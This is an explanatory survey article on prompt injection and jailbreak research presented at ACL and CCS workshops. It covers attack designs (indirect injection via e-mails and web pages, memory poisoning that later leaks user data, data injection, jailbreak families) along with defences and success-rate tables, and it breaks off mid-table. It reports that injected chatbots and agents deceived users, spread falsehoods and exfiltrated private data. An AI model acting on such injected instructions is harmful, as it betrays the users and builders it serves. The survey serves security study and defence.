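# Security of large language models against prompt injection and jailbreaks, as studied in the ACL and CCS workshops

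## What are prompt injection and jailbreaks, and which workshops study them?

Prompt injection and jailbreaking are attacks on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In a prompt injection, the model treats an attacker's text as an instruction, against the wishes of the person who built the application or the person using it. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model produces something its developer trained it to refuse. Both attacks can consist of ordinary language and don't require a stolen password or a programming error, so they concern researchers in both language and security. Language researchers meet under the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), and security researchers meet at the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS). Both run workshops, which are small specialist meetings attached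 to a large conference.

### How everything ends up in one sequence

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words turned into numbers, and calculates the probability of each possible next token, p(next token | token 1, token 2, …, token n). The application picks a likely token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the calculation again. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are learned numbers, often billions of them. Anything else that should influence the answer has to be among the n tokens.

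Suppose a public library has a chat assistant, and its programmer instructs it to give short answers to questions about opening hours and the catalogue. These instructions, which the application places before the user's message, are called the system prompt. When a visitor asks whether the library opens on Sunday, the application fetches the opening-hours page and joins the system prompt, the question and the page end to end. If they are 300, 20 and 900 tokens long, the model receives a sequence of 1,220 numbers, plus a few separators. Token 150 came from the programmer and token 700 from whoever last edited the page, but the same weights process both, and the input doesn't include a record of who wrote each token or whether that person is allowed to give the model instructions.

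Separators are special tokens that mark where the builder's text stops and the user's begins. Developers train models on examples in which the builder's text takes priority when the two conflict. This only partly works, because separators are tokens in the same sequence as everything else, and their effect is a learned tendency that other text can outweigh. Database programmers had a similar problem with SQL injection, where a visitor types a database command into a form meant for a name. They addressed it by sending the command and the visitor's input separately, so that the database never runs the input as code. A standard language model has no separate channel for the user's input. The announcement of *Resilient AI* (2026), a workshop at the research centre ScaDS.AI Dresden/Leipzig, traces the security risks of these models to the same design, in which they interpret instructions "without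 reliable mechanisms to distinguish trusted from adversarial inputs".

### Who attacks whom

The organisers of LLMSEC, an ACL workshop on the security of language models, describe their subject as inputs leading to outputs that "model creators, owners, or users do not want". These parties want different things, and the attacks differ in whose wishes they violate.

In a direct prompt injection, a user attacks an application using only its text box, and any harm falls on the application's builder. For example, a visitor tells a library's AI assistant to forget its earlier instructions and answer only in rhyme, and it does. This example is harmless, but the same kind of message might get an assistant to reveal a confidential system prompt or promise a refund that the company never authorised.

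In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who may never use the application. The attacker only has to put instructions in material the model reads while working, such as a web page, an e-mail or a file. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a café's reviews, one of which tells AI systems to finish with praise for the carrot cake. If the attack works, the summary includes that praise. The victim is the user, who has done nothing unusual, and the attacker probably never sees the result. Greshake and colleagues described this class of attack in a 2023 paper at AISec, the older of the two CCS workshops below. Conferences now have to guard against injection themselves. Under ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* for 2026, the chairs may reject without review any submission that attempts prompt injection to disrupt the reviewing. Such an attempt can only succeed if a reviewer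 gives the paper to a language model, and CCS separately forbids reviewers to upload submissions to public ones.

A jailbreak also comes from the user, but it bypasses the training the developer gave the model, regardless of what the builder of the application wrote. Suppose a developer trained a model never to reveal the endings of detective novels, and a user got an ending anyway by asking for a scene in which two characters discuss it. In serious cases, the people harmed are mostly outside the conversation, such as the targets of whatever the model helped to produce. Many jailbreaks require only a chat window, though some attackers have the whole model on their own computer.

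Direct injection and jailbreaking overlap, since one message can override both the builder's instructions and the developer's training. Researchers also do not use the terms consistently. In the *Proceedings of the First Workshop on LLM Security (LLMSEC)*, which Derczynski, Novikova and Chen edited in 2025, Sorkhpour and colleagues use "prompt injection" for an automated search for prompts that get past a model's defences, which many others would call jailbreaking. "Guardrail" also has two senses. Several authors in that volume use it for the refusals trained into the model itself. In its narrower sense, which is more useful for comparing defences, a guardrail is a separate filter that inspects a model's inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful or malicious.

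### What is at stake, and how researchers measure it

The library assistant already uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a design in which an application fetches documents and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. An agent is a language model that can also call tools, such as search, e-mail or a code runner, and act on the results over several steps. Each tool's output goes back into the token sequence, so an instruction picked up in one step can steer later ones. Such an instruction could make an agent send an e-mail, while the worst outcome with a plain chatbot is usually bad text.

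Security researchers classify such damage by which of three goals it undermines: confidentiality (information reaches only those entitled to it), integrity (nobody alters data or actions without permission) and availability (the service works when people need it). Johann Rehberger, an independent researcher, gave a keynote at LLMSEC on how prompt injection undermines all three. In his abstract, published in ACL's *The First Workshop on LLM Security* (2025), he writes that prompt injection was first identified in 2022 and refers to documented exploits in products from OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google. For example, an injected message might make an e-mail agent forward private correspondence (confidentiality), misreport what a colleague wrote (integrity) or loop until it has used up its budget (availability).

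Jailbreaks fit this scheme less well. When a user gets a model to write something forbidden, there may be no leaked secret or altered record, and the service still runs normally. Calling this a breach of the integrity of the developer's policy stretches the word "integrity". Jailbreaks belong about as much to research on harmful content as to classical computer security, which helps explain why workshops without "security" in their names cover them.

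How hard an attack is depends on the attacker's access to the model. White-box access, which anyone who downloads an openly released model has, includes the model's internal numbers. Black-box access, which customers of a closed chatbot have, is limited to inputs and outputs. White-box access to an open model can still help against a closed one, because attackers can prepare on the first before attacking the second. Hackett and colleagues report in the LLMSEC proceedings that this raised their success against black-box filters.

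Anyone who has a copy of a model's weights can also run the model without supervision and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. Some researchers therefore work on model locks, technical measures meant to make a model useless or impossible to retrain without authorisation. Attackers may not need the weights to copy a model's behaviour or parameters, because they can query the model and learn from its answers, a method called model extraction.

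Researchers usually measure attacks by their attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal under a stated test. Thirty successes in 200 attempts make an ASR of 15%. Interpreting an ASR requires knowing how the attempts were chosen, because a defence that stops a fixed list of attacks can still fail against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. A low ASR is also not enough to recommend a guardrail, since one that blocked every message would have an ASR of zero but be useless. Researchers therefore also look at over-defence, the blocking of harmless inputs because they resemble attacks. Kholkar and Ahuja built CAPTURE, a benchmark they presented at LLMSEC, to test detection and over-defence together.

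### The workshops at CCS

AISec, the ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security, is much older than chatbots. Its topic list still includes spam, malware and network intrusion, all areas where a learning system faces an opponent who adapts. The 19th edition took place in The Hague on 15 November 2026. The programme in AISec's *19th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2026) has 39 papers across two poster sessions, 15 on using AI for security and privacy and 24 on the security and privacy of AI itself. Eight of the papers also got a ten-minute talk. The 2025 workshop in Taipei had 24 papers, according to the list in AISec's *18th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2025), and five of their titles mention prompt injection or jailbreaks.

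Language models have since become more central to AISec. The 2026 call for papers added a block of topics on AI safety, including guardrails for autonomous agents and red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. All four papers that the workshop honoured in 2026, two winners and two runners-up, concern language models or agents. In one of the winners, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese use prompt injection as a defence against intruders who hack with a language model. Boris Köpf of Microsoft gave a keynote on information-flow control, which labels data by trust and secrecy, roughly the information that a token sequence lacks. The method carries these labels through a computation and enforces rules on where the data may go.

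LAMPS is newer and narrower in scope. It began in 2024 with a focus on the privacy and cybersecurity of large AI systems, especially where these affect critical infrastructure (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024, in *LAMPS '24*). Its name then stood for Large AI Systems and Models with Privacy and Safety Analysis. The 2025 edition changed "Safety" to "Security" but was introduced in almost the same words (Lam, Liu and colleagues, 2025, in *LAMPS '25*). ACM CCS (2025) scheduled LAMPS for 13 October, before the main conference, and AISec for 17 October, after it. The 2025 LAMPS call for submissions listed topics ranging from security vulnerabilities in large models to anonymisation and synthetic data, and an invited talk covered the risks of fine-tuning and ways to mitigate jailbreaks.

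### The workshops at ACL venues

LLMSEC is the only ACL workshop devoted to the subject. It belongs to SIGSEC, the association's special interest group on security, whose founders proposed the group in July 2023. In its launch announcement, SIGSEC listed bridging information security and computational linguistics as one of its aims, and added that the security side was already pursuing this link. In a welcome message that October, SIGSEC (2023) promised members an annual research workshop. The first took place in Vienna on 1 August 2025, alongside the ACL's main conference. The organisers received 34 submissions and accepted 16, six as talks and ten as posters; the published volume contains 15 papers.

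The LLMSEC call covers the whole life of a model, from training data through fine-tuning to daily use, including the decision whether to release it. Its topics include prompt injection, guardrails, the security of RAG, data poisoning (planting harmful examples in what a model learns from), attacks through the software supply chain, denial of service, and related legal and ethical questions. It also lists the definition of a vulnerability as an open research topic. The organisers particularly welcome rigorous qualitative work, because researchers are still working out how to understand the field. They also invite "war stories", a security tradition in which practitioners describe an investigation or operation. A war story may run to four pages and needs no new measurements, provided it is illuminating to the audience. This format suits attacks on commercial products, since companies often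 see and deflect attacks without publishing the details.

The annual LLMSEC series seems to have stalled. Neither the list of workshops from ACL (2026) nor EACL's *Workshops* (2026), the list for the association's European conference, includes a second LLMSEC. The entry for the *Special Interest Group for Security* in the ACL Anthology, the association's archive of papers, has the 2025 volume and nothing later. A second edition may still be held at another venue.

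TrustNLP, the Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing, has run for longer, since 2021. Its sixth edition was a half-day meeting in San Diego on 4 July 2026. *From Interpretability to Control* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a history written largely by the workshop's organisers, counts 8 proceedings papers in the first edition, 41 in the sixth and 144 in all. It classes 27 of them under robustness and adversarial attacks, with none in 2021 or 2022 and between five and eight every year since. After ChatGPT's release, the early work on fairness and on explaining models' decisions gave way to a wider mix of topics, with factual accuracy growing fastest.

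The figure of 27 is less certain than it looks. One author labelled every paper from its title and abstract, two language models did the same, and the author then settled the disagreements. The models' agreement with the author on robustness, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.75 and 0.71. Agreement was only about 0.5 on the related theme of ethics and safety, and Gupta and colleagues point out that a paper on how safety degrades under attack could fit either theme. Only a minority of the work there is on attacks in any case, although the call in TrustNLP's *The 6th Trustworthy NLP Workshop at ACL 2026* (2026) explicitly lists red-teaming and adversarial attacks as topics.

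PrivateNLP met in the same city a day earlier, also for half a day, with 14 talks and a keynote. It focuses on confidentiality: what models memorise from their training data, how an outsider can extract it, and how to train on personal text without exposing anyone. The topics in PrivateNLP's *Seventh Workshop on Privacy in Natural Language Processing* (2026) don't include prompt injection, but work on agents is bringing the workshop closer to that subject. Shayesteh and Wilson spoke there about how the descriptions of an agent's tools may lead the model to disclose too much, and Rammouz and colleagues spoke about access control inside the model.

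### What the two communities bring, and what a workshop paper is worth

The LLMSEC organisers acknowledged that expertise in computational linguistics does not guarantee expertise in security, or vice versa. The 2025 proceedings show some of what linguists add. Upadhayay and Behzadan built a filter for 132 languages, because attackers can switch to a language that English-centred filters handle badly. Tasawong and colleagues examined whether safety filters respond to the meaning of a request or merely to certain keywords. Security researchers are used to specifying the attacker. The machine-learning track of ACM CCS requires a threat model that covers who the attacker is, which part of the system is exposed, whether the attack generalises beyond one model, and whether it is practical. Some people belong to both communities, including Giorgio Severi of Microsoft, who served on the programme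 committees of both LLMSEC and AISec.

Workshop papers differ from main-conference papers less in length than in what reviewers will accept. AISec allows ten pages plus two of appendices, and CCS allows twelve plus appendices. CCS rejects surveys and treats collections of examples or trial-and-error probes as out of scope. It also expects authors to supply the code and data behind their results, or to explain why they can't. AISec accepts position papers and reviews that systematise earlier research. It encourages authors to share code and data but requires it only for papers that propose a benchmark. LLMSEC is more permissive still and accepts war stories.

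Workshop papers go through peer review. Under the joint ACL call for workshops for 2026, organisers should plan for three reviews per paper, and LLMSEC rejected more than half of its submissions. TrustNLP and PrivateNLP also have a fast track for papers already reviewed at larger ACL venues, with a minimum average score of 2.75 at TrustNLP and 2.5 at PrivateNLP. Both let authors present work without including it in the proceedings, so that they can publish it elsewhere later, whereas AISec publishes every accepted paper in its proceedings. A workshop result on prompt injection may therefore be an early version of a larger study, or a small finding that nobody has followed up. It is worth checking how many models and attempts an attack success rate from such a paper is based on before relying on it.

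## How can text in a document or web page take over an application?

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker has no access to the victim's conversation, the system prompt or the model. Early research on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing into the chat window. The paper compares a model that processes outside text to a computer running untrusted code.

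### What the 2023 attacks achieved

An attacker can place an injection in web pages, e-mails, code repositories, or text that a user copies from a website without noticing what it includes. A short injection can direct the model to a longer one stored elsewhere. Greshake and colleagues sorted the possible harms into six classes adapted from conventional computer security: information gathering, fraud, intrusion, malware, manipulated content and loss of availability.

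Their main live target was Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. To avoid affecting other users, they kept their test pages off the public web and opened them locally in Microsoft's Edge browser, where a sidebar let Bing Chat read the open page. In one session, the tester played an ordinary user and asked about the weather. The chatbot made small talk, learned that the user was a journalist, obtained a name and offered a link meant to carry that name to the attacker. The injected text had set the goal but included no script for the conversation. In other sessions, Bing Chat denied that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize, or excluded the New York Times as a source and ran searches to justify doing so. Bing Chat ended a session when a user typed a jailbreak, but it accepted the same kind of text from a page.

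Greshake and colleagues showed some of the more alarming harms only on mock applications they had built. An e-mail client forwarded the injection to the user's contacts, as a computer worm would. An assistant with a memory went back to normal after a reset, then fell under the attacker's control again when the user asked it to recall the previous conversation. Attacks on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, worked in small examples but much less well inside larger programs.

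These results are dated, but they show that the attacks were possible against products of early 2023. Greshake and colleagues measured no success rates, though they reported that their injections often worked on the first attempt. They disclosed the problem to OpenAI and Microsoft. Later researchers still use their threat model, including in most of the 2026 work below.

### One message through an e-mail assistant

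Suppose Maria asks an assistant every morning to summarise her new e-mail. The assistant can read and search her mailbox and send messages from her account. An attacker wants a contract that is somewhere in that mailbox.

1. The attacker's message arrives. Data flows from the attacker to Maria's inbox, as with any e-mail, and the model has not yet seen it.
2. The assistant reads the message. Maria asks for her summary, and the application copies the new e-mails into the token sequence after the system prompt and her request. Data flows from the inbox into the model's input, where the attacker's words and Maria's are now side by side.
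3. The plan changes. The model should write a summary next, but it treats part of the message as an instruction and requests a search for the contract. The attacker's text has now influenced the choice of tool.
4. The tools act. The application runs the search and adds the contract to the sequence. The model then requests an outgoing e-mail, which the application sends with Maria's authority. Data flows from her private mailbox to the attacker.
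5. Maria gets her summary. It may be perfectly accurate, in which case she has no reason to suspect anything.

Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none. Every tool in the example works as its programmer intended. The attack fails if the model ignores the instruction at step 3. A rule against sending e-mail after reading outside messages would stop it at step 4, even if the model followed the instruction.

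### Files that people and software read differently

The text a model gets from a file may differ from what a person sees when opening it. Before a RAG application can search a collection of documents, a program called a data loader turns each file into plain text. Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues (2025) studied this step for Word, HTML and PDF files in *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text*. Their attacks either obscure content that the loader should have extracted or insert content that a human reader is unlikely to notice. They report an attack success rate of 74.4% against five popular loaders, tested in 357 scenarios. They also found high success rates in a separate test on six complete RAG systems, including Google's NotebookLM and OpenAI Assistants.

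How an application reads a file can matter more than which company trained the model. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) tests four models in Notion, a document application that lets users choose between models. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro relied only on the extracted text, and the attacks misled them in all five scenarios. Grok 4.6 resisted all five because it also examined an image of the page as a person would see it. GLM-5.3 examined the image in only one scenario, which was also the only one it answered correctly. The paper concludes that an attack's success depends on the ingestion path and not on the model, but the two are hard to separate in Notion because the models differed in whether they looked at the image.

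*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) describes a RAG attack in which a single planted document is meant to force the same answer to every question.

### Injections that wait in memory

Many assistants now store information about their users between sessions, so an injection can outlast the conversation it arrived in. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Piet and colleagues, 2026), a runner-up for the paper awards at AISec, measured how well such attacks work and the trade-offs involved in stopping them.

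The attacker sends a single e-mail. When the assistant reads the inbox, the attacker's text enters its long-term memory and stays inactive until the user mentions a sensitive matter, such as a tax return or an illness, some sessions later. The assistant then e-mails the user's message to the attacker. Earlier studies of memory poisoning assumed that the attacker could write to the memory directly or was a user of the system. Das and colleagues assume that the attacker has neither kind of access but knows the system prompt, the tools and the type of memory.

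They built a simulated e-mail assistant and gave it one of four memories at a time:

- Context memory keeps the whole conversation history in the model's input and drops the oldest part when space runs out.
- RAG memory cuts the history into short pieces and adds the eight that best match the user's latest message.
- Explicit memory is a list that the model updates through a tool when the user asks it to remember something. The whole list goes into the system prompt.
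- Mem0, an open-source program, uses a second model to reduce each exchange to short facts, reconciles them with older facts and adds the ten most relevant.

The attacks were adaptive, meaning that an automated search refined each one against a particular memory and defence. Das and colleagues then tested each attack on cases not used in the search. They counted an attack as successful only if the attacker received all the personal information in the user's message. Each figure is an average of 60 runs, from four test cases on each of five topics, repeated three times.

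With no defence and 100 harmless sessions between the e-mail and the sensitive message, the attack succeeded against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in 80% to 100% of runs, depending on the type of memory. Against OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, the success rate ranged from 15% with explicit memory to 85% with Mem0. The headline range of 85% to 100% therefore refers to the most vulnerable memory type for each model. Attacks tuned on GPT-5-mini worked unchanged on the larger GPT-5 in 70% of runs with RAG memory, but in none with Mem0.

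Waiting did not consistently weaken the attack, but the results depended heavily on the order of the harmless sessions. When Das and colleagues shuffled those sessions 20 times for context memory, the attack success rate was 100% in 14 runs and far lower in the others. The 100% for Gemini with context memory is therefore less certain than it appears.

The attacker's text has to get into memory, be retrieved in a later session and then trigger an e-mail. Each of the four defences targets one of these steps. Two restrict what goes into memory. One of them stores only the user's own messages, and the other stops storing anything from a session once the assistant has read untrusted material. A third limits each memory entry to 80 characters, which tends to separate the trigger from the instruction. The fourth is a form of information-flow control that stops the assistant from sending e-mail in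 any session that contains untrusted data, including data retrieved from memory.

The table gives the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro after 100 harmless sessions. Each cell shows the ASR, then usefulness, both as percentages. Usefulness is the average success rate across seven kinds of ordinary task without an attack. A dash means the defence does not apply to that memory.

| Defence | Explicit | Mem0 | RAG | Context |
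|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85 / 74 | 80 / 94 | 85 / 99 | 100 / 86 |
| Store only user messages | – | 10 / 76 | 5 / 89 | 5 / 75 |
| Store nothing after untrusted reading | 0 / 54 | 5 / 66 | 5 / 71 | 0 / 57 |
| Limit entries to 80 characters | 85 / 59 | 20 / 79 | 30 / 89 | – |
| Information-flow control | 0 / 51 | 0 / 65 | 0 / 71 | 0 / 57 |

Averages like these can hide the complete loss of one kind of task. Das and colleagues therefore also report the harmonic mean, which for success rates x₁ to x₇ is 7 / (1/x₁ + … + 1/x₇) and falls to zero if any rate is zero. With RAG memory and information-flow control, average usefulness is 71% but the harmonic mean is zero, because the assistant can no longer read the inbox and then send a reply, which is many people's main reason for having an e-mail assistant.

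The other defences have different drawbacks. Storing only the user's messages preserves most tasks, but the assistant often can't recall its own earlier suggestions. With RAG memory, Gemini's success at recalling them fell from 95% to 25%. If the assistant stores nothing after reading untrusted text, it can't later recall anything from a session in which it read e-mail. The length limit does little harm to RAG memory but leaves an attack success rate of 30%. With explicit memory, it didn't protect Gemini at all, because the attacks could be made short enough to fit.

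Only information-flow control comes with a proof. Reading the inbox marks a session as tainted, anything saved afterwards carries the same mark, and retrieving a marked entry taints the new session. A later session under the attacker's influence must have retrieved the marked text, so it is tainted and can't send the stolen data. The proof assumes that the marks follow the data everywhere, so it doesn't cover an agent that copies tainted content into an unmarked entry.

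Das and colleagues suggest different defences for different users. RAG memory gave the best trade-offs in their tests. With it, storing only user messages suited people who handle a lot of e-mail, and storing nothing after the assistant had read untrusted content suited those who mainly want it to remember things. They tested these defences on one simulated assistant and did not combine them with other kinds of protection, which a real product might have.

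### False data instead of instructions

In all these e-mail attacks, the model follows an instruction that it should only have read. An attacker can instead leave the user's task unchanged and falsify the information the model uses to carry it out. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the difference formally. An agent's input consists of instructions I, trusted data T and untrusted data U. In an e-mail, for example, the sender's address belongs to T because the mail service supplies it, and the body belongs to U because anyone can write it. The attacker always adds text A to U. The model then behaves as if A were part of I in an instruction injection, or part of T in a data injection.

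Suppose Maria asks her assistant to do what her colleague Alice requested that morning. The assistant reads an e-mail from a stranger and mistakes part of its body for a separate message from Alice. It then follows Maria's instruction but carries out a request that Alice never made. A defence that separates instructions from data does little to prevent this, because the forged message and the genuine ones are all data.

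The results of Choi and colleagues fit this explanation. Against leading agent defences, instruction injections succeeded in at most 0.7% of attempts, while data injections succeeded in up to 50%. The researchers also demonstrated data injections on commercial products, including attacks that made Claude in Chrome click unwanted items and made the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI run unwanted commands. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged the researchers' reports.

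Data injection in this sense forges the origin of information. Simpler attacks put a false statement in a document. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections on models that draft compliance documents from technical sources. Injections inside the source document succeeded 57% of the time on average, compared with 73% for those added to the prompt. Falsification succeeded most often by both routes, and attempts to override the model's instructions succeeded least often overall.

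*Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) points out that detectors designed to find instructions will miss a document that contains only a false claim. Such claims don't always mislead the model, though. The paper cites an experiment by Thornton in which comments saying that code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models. This may be because a reviewer can check the code itself, whereas a model summarising a specification often has nothing to compare it with.

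Researchers disagree on whether planting false data counts as prompt injection. Choi and colleagues treat data injection as a category of indirect prompt injection. *DenialRAG* (2026), which covers planting false documents in RAG collections, treats such poisoning as a separate threat. If prompt injection means getting a model to take an attacker's text as an instruction, false data falls outside the definition. A product that claims to stop prompt injection may therefore offer no protection against false data.

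### Classifying injections by context

Greshake and colleagues classified injections by the harm they cause. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, classify them by properties that affect which defences can work. They argue that an injection cannot be judged from its text alone. For example, a document may include a sentence asking the reader to send a completed report to a certain address. That sentence is a legitimate command if the user has told the agent to follow the document's instructions, but it is only content if the user wants a summary.

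The classification has nine dimensions with two categories each. Three depend mainly on the attacker's text: whether it comes in one piece or several, whether a person could understand it without decoding it, and whether it takes effect only under a certain condition. Three depend on the user's task: whether the injection is on the same topic, whether it changes the agent's choice of actions or only their content, and whether it is meant to leave the original task intact. The last three depend on the system: whether it treats the source as trusted, whether the user can see the text, and whether the attack is meant to change something the agent retains, such as its memory.

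These differences affect which attacks a defense or test can detect. A check on the agent's actions can catch an injection that makes it pay an invoice when the user only wanted a summary. The same check would miss an injection that makes the summary give a total of $50 instead of $500, because every action looks normal. The memory attack of Das and colleagues waits for a condition and changes what the agent retains, so a single-session test would miss the harm.

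Chang and colleagues used the nine dimensions to examine nine benchmarks. The dimensions form 36 pairs, each with four combinations of categories, for a total of 144 combinations. Of these, 19 did not occur in any benchmark, and most of those involved rarer properties, such as hidden text or attacks split into several pieces. A benchmark's size was a poor guide to its coverage. LLMail-Inject, for example, has 208,095 distinct attacks, but they all belong to four scenarios.

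A model that resists every attack in a benchmark can still be vulnerable. Chang and colleagues ran 40 cases from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for agents, on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna with no added defence, and none of the attacks succeeded. They then generated variants that waited for a condition, stayed on the user's topic and changed only content, and seven of the 40 worked. Forty cases are too few to estimate the success rate precisely.

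### Turning the weakness against intruders

An AI agent that breaks into computers has the same weakness as Maria's assistant, because it has to read text that its target controls. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024), which later won an award at AISec 2026, uses this weakness in a defence called Mantis. Mantis runs decoy services with deliberate flaws alongside a network's real ones. When an intruder exploits a decoy, which legitimate users have no reason to do, Mantis puts an injection in the reply. The passive version traps the agent in pointless work that wastes its operator's time and money, while the active version gets the agent to expose the attacker's machine.

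Pasquini and colleagues counted a defence as successful only if the intruder failed and the sabotage worked. By that standard, Mantis was more than 95% effective against agents running on 2024 models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They ran all their tests in isolated environments, partly because hacking back raises legal and ethical problems. Mantis also depends on the attacker's model being easy to inject, so it will become less effective if intruders switch to more resistant models.

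## How do jailbreaks work, and which models resist them?

The main obstacle to a jailbreak is the model's training to refuse. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a vast collection of writing. Its developer then trains it to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. Both stages adjust the same weights, so refusal is a learned tendency that competes with others, not a rule the program checks before answering.

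Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two explanations for why refusal training fails, one of which they called competing objectives. In the earlier example of the detective novels, a user who asks for a scene about the ending is also asking for fiction. The developer trained the model to write fiction, and that tendency may be stronger than the tendency to refuse. The start of an answer matters a great deal because the model writes one token at a time, and in ordinary text an answer that begins by complying seldom turns into a refusal halfway through.

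The other explanation is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers a wide range of languages, formats and styles, while safety training uses a smaller and less varied set of examples. The model can therefore process some inputs that are unlike anything it learned to refuse. For example, a model trained only on English examples to refuse to reveal the endings of detective novels might still reveal them when asked in Welsh.

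More varied safety training should narrow this mismatch, but helping and refusing will still compete as long as developers train for both. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models would not solve the problem and might worsen it, since a larger model acquires abilities that its safety training doesn't cover. They argued that safety mechanisms have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

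To test the explanations, the researchers used them to design attacks on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful requests, including all 32 from the developers' own red-teaming. An answer counted as a success if it was on topic, even if it was wrong. One attack stopped working entirely when the researchers reversed its instructions, so the content of the instructions mattered, not just their unusual form.

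Those models are long out of date, but researchers still use the explanations. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that combined techniques can defeat a model that resists each one alone, and attributes this to mismatched generalisation. Successful attacks built from a theory show that it is useful, but they don't establish what happens inside the model. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) says the reasons for these failures are not well enough understood, and tries to refine both explanations by examining which kinds of language each stage of training covered.

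### The main families

Published jailbreaks differ in what they exploit:

- Framing presents the request as fiction, role-play or professional work, so that refusing conflicts with being helpful.
- Language attacks use a language, or a mixture of languages, that safety training covered thinly.
- Modality attacks deliver the request as something other than typed text, such as an image.
- Long-context attacks rely on very long inputs, in which harmful material may be a small part or nearly everything.
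- Multi-turn attacks spread the request over a conversation. No single message need look objectionable, and the attacker can adjust after each answer.
- Automated search uses a program, often another language model, to propose prompts, score the answers and try again. It looks for whichever of the other weaknesses the target has.

Two papers in the LLMSEC proceedings edited by Derczynski and colleagues each mainly present a bypass, one using humour and the other using automated search, and both report success.

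### Reasoning models compared with ordinary ones

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that this helps a model apply safety policies and resist attempts to get around them. The extra steps could also give an attacker more to exploit, or lead the model to justify complying.

*Weakest Link in the Chain* (Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin, 2025) compared three pairs of openly released models, each a reasoning model and an ordinary one: DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron 49B with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers ran 35 attack tests, called probes, from garak, an open-source testing tool. Only full compliance counted as a success. The reasoning models had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 42.51%, compared with 45.53% for the ordinary ones.

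| Attack type | Probes | Ordinary models, ASR (%) | Reasoning models, ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tree search | 1 | 30.8 | 63.0 |
| Adversarial text added at the end | 1 | 7.7 | 29.9 |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 17 | 37.6 | 41.5 |
| Terminal control codes | 2 | 49.4 | 53.2 |
| Prompt injection | 6 | 67.4 | 58.2 |
| Requests for malware | 4 | 84.4 | 65.5 |
| Cross-site scripting | 4 | 33.1 | 4.4 |

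The probes for control codes and cross-site scripting check whether a model will output text that could make a terminal or web browser run an attacker's commands. They are closer to conventional software security than to jailbreaking.

The three-point difference in the averages means very little. Role-play accounts for almost half the probes, so the average depends heavily on the mix of attack types. If each of the seven types counted equally, the order would reverse, with about 45.1% for the reasoning models and 44.4% for the others. Krishna and colleagues report no significance test. Reasoning is also not the only difference within the pairs. The Llama models come from different companies and have different sizes, and one of the Qwen models specialises in code.

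The large differences within attack types should also be read cautiously. Reasoning models did 32 points worse against tree search, but this result comes from a single probe, and the percentages are consistent with 27 attempts per model. The attack's success rate rose from 3.7% to 81.5% in the DeepSeek pair and from 40.7% to 81.5% in the Qwen pair, but fell from 48.1% to 25.9% in the Llama pair. The pairs split the same way when the attack added text to the end of a prompt.

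Reasoning models did 29.8 points better on cross-site scripting (28.7 by the averages in the table). All three did better than their non-reasoning counterparts, although the difference for Qwen was very small. All three also did better on malware requests, but still complied more than 60% of the time. They did slightly worse against role-play. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that reasoning helps a model recognise openly malicious requests, but not that it protects against jailbreaks in general. A later study, summarised in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Smarter, Not Safer* (2025), found that advanced reasoning made models easier to jailbreak.

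### Other languages and pictures of text

Derner and Batistič (2025), in *Beyond Words*, tested language and modality together. They translated harmful requests from English into six other languages and presented each version, including the English original, as typed text and as a picture of the text, both with and without a jailbreak in the system prompt. They tried every combination on three models, using three samples of 140 requests, for a total of 35,280 conversations. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was harmful and whether it was a refusal.

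The table gives the average ASR without the added jailbreak, in per cent, first for typed text and then for a picture of the same text.

| Language | GPT-4.1 mini | Llama 4 Scout | Qwen2-VL 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 → 5 | 11 → 4 | 2 → 3 |
| Spanish | 1 → 10 | 2 → 4 | 1 → 2 |
| French | 1 → 13 | 4 → 8 | 1 → 4 |
| German | 2 → 19 | 5 → 5 | 4 → 7 |
| Czech | 1 → 15 | 4 → 19 | 2 → 22 |
| Slovenian | 2 → 21 | 5 → 22 | 9 → 29 |
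| Valencian | 1 → 32 | 3 → 6 | 5 → 16 |

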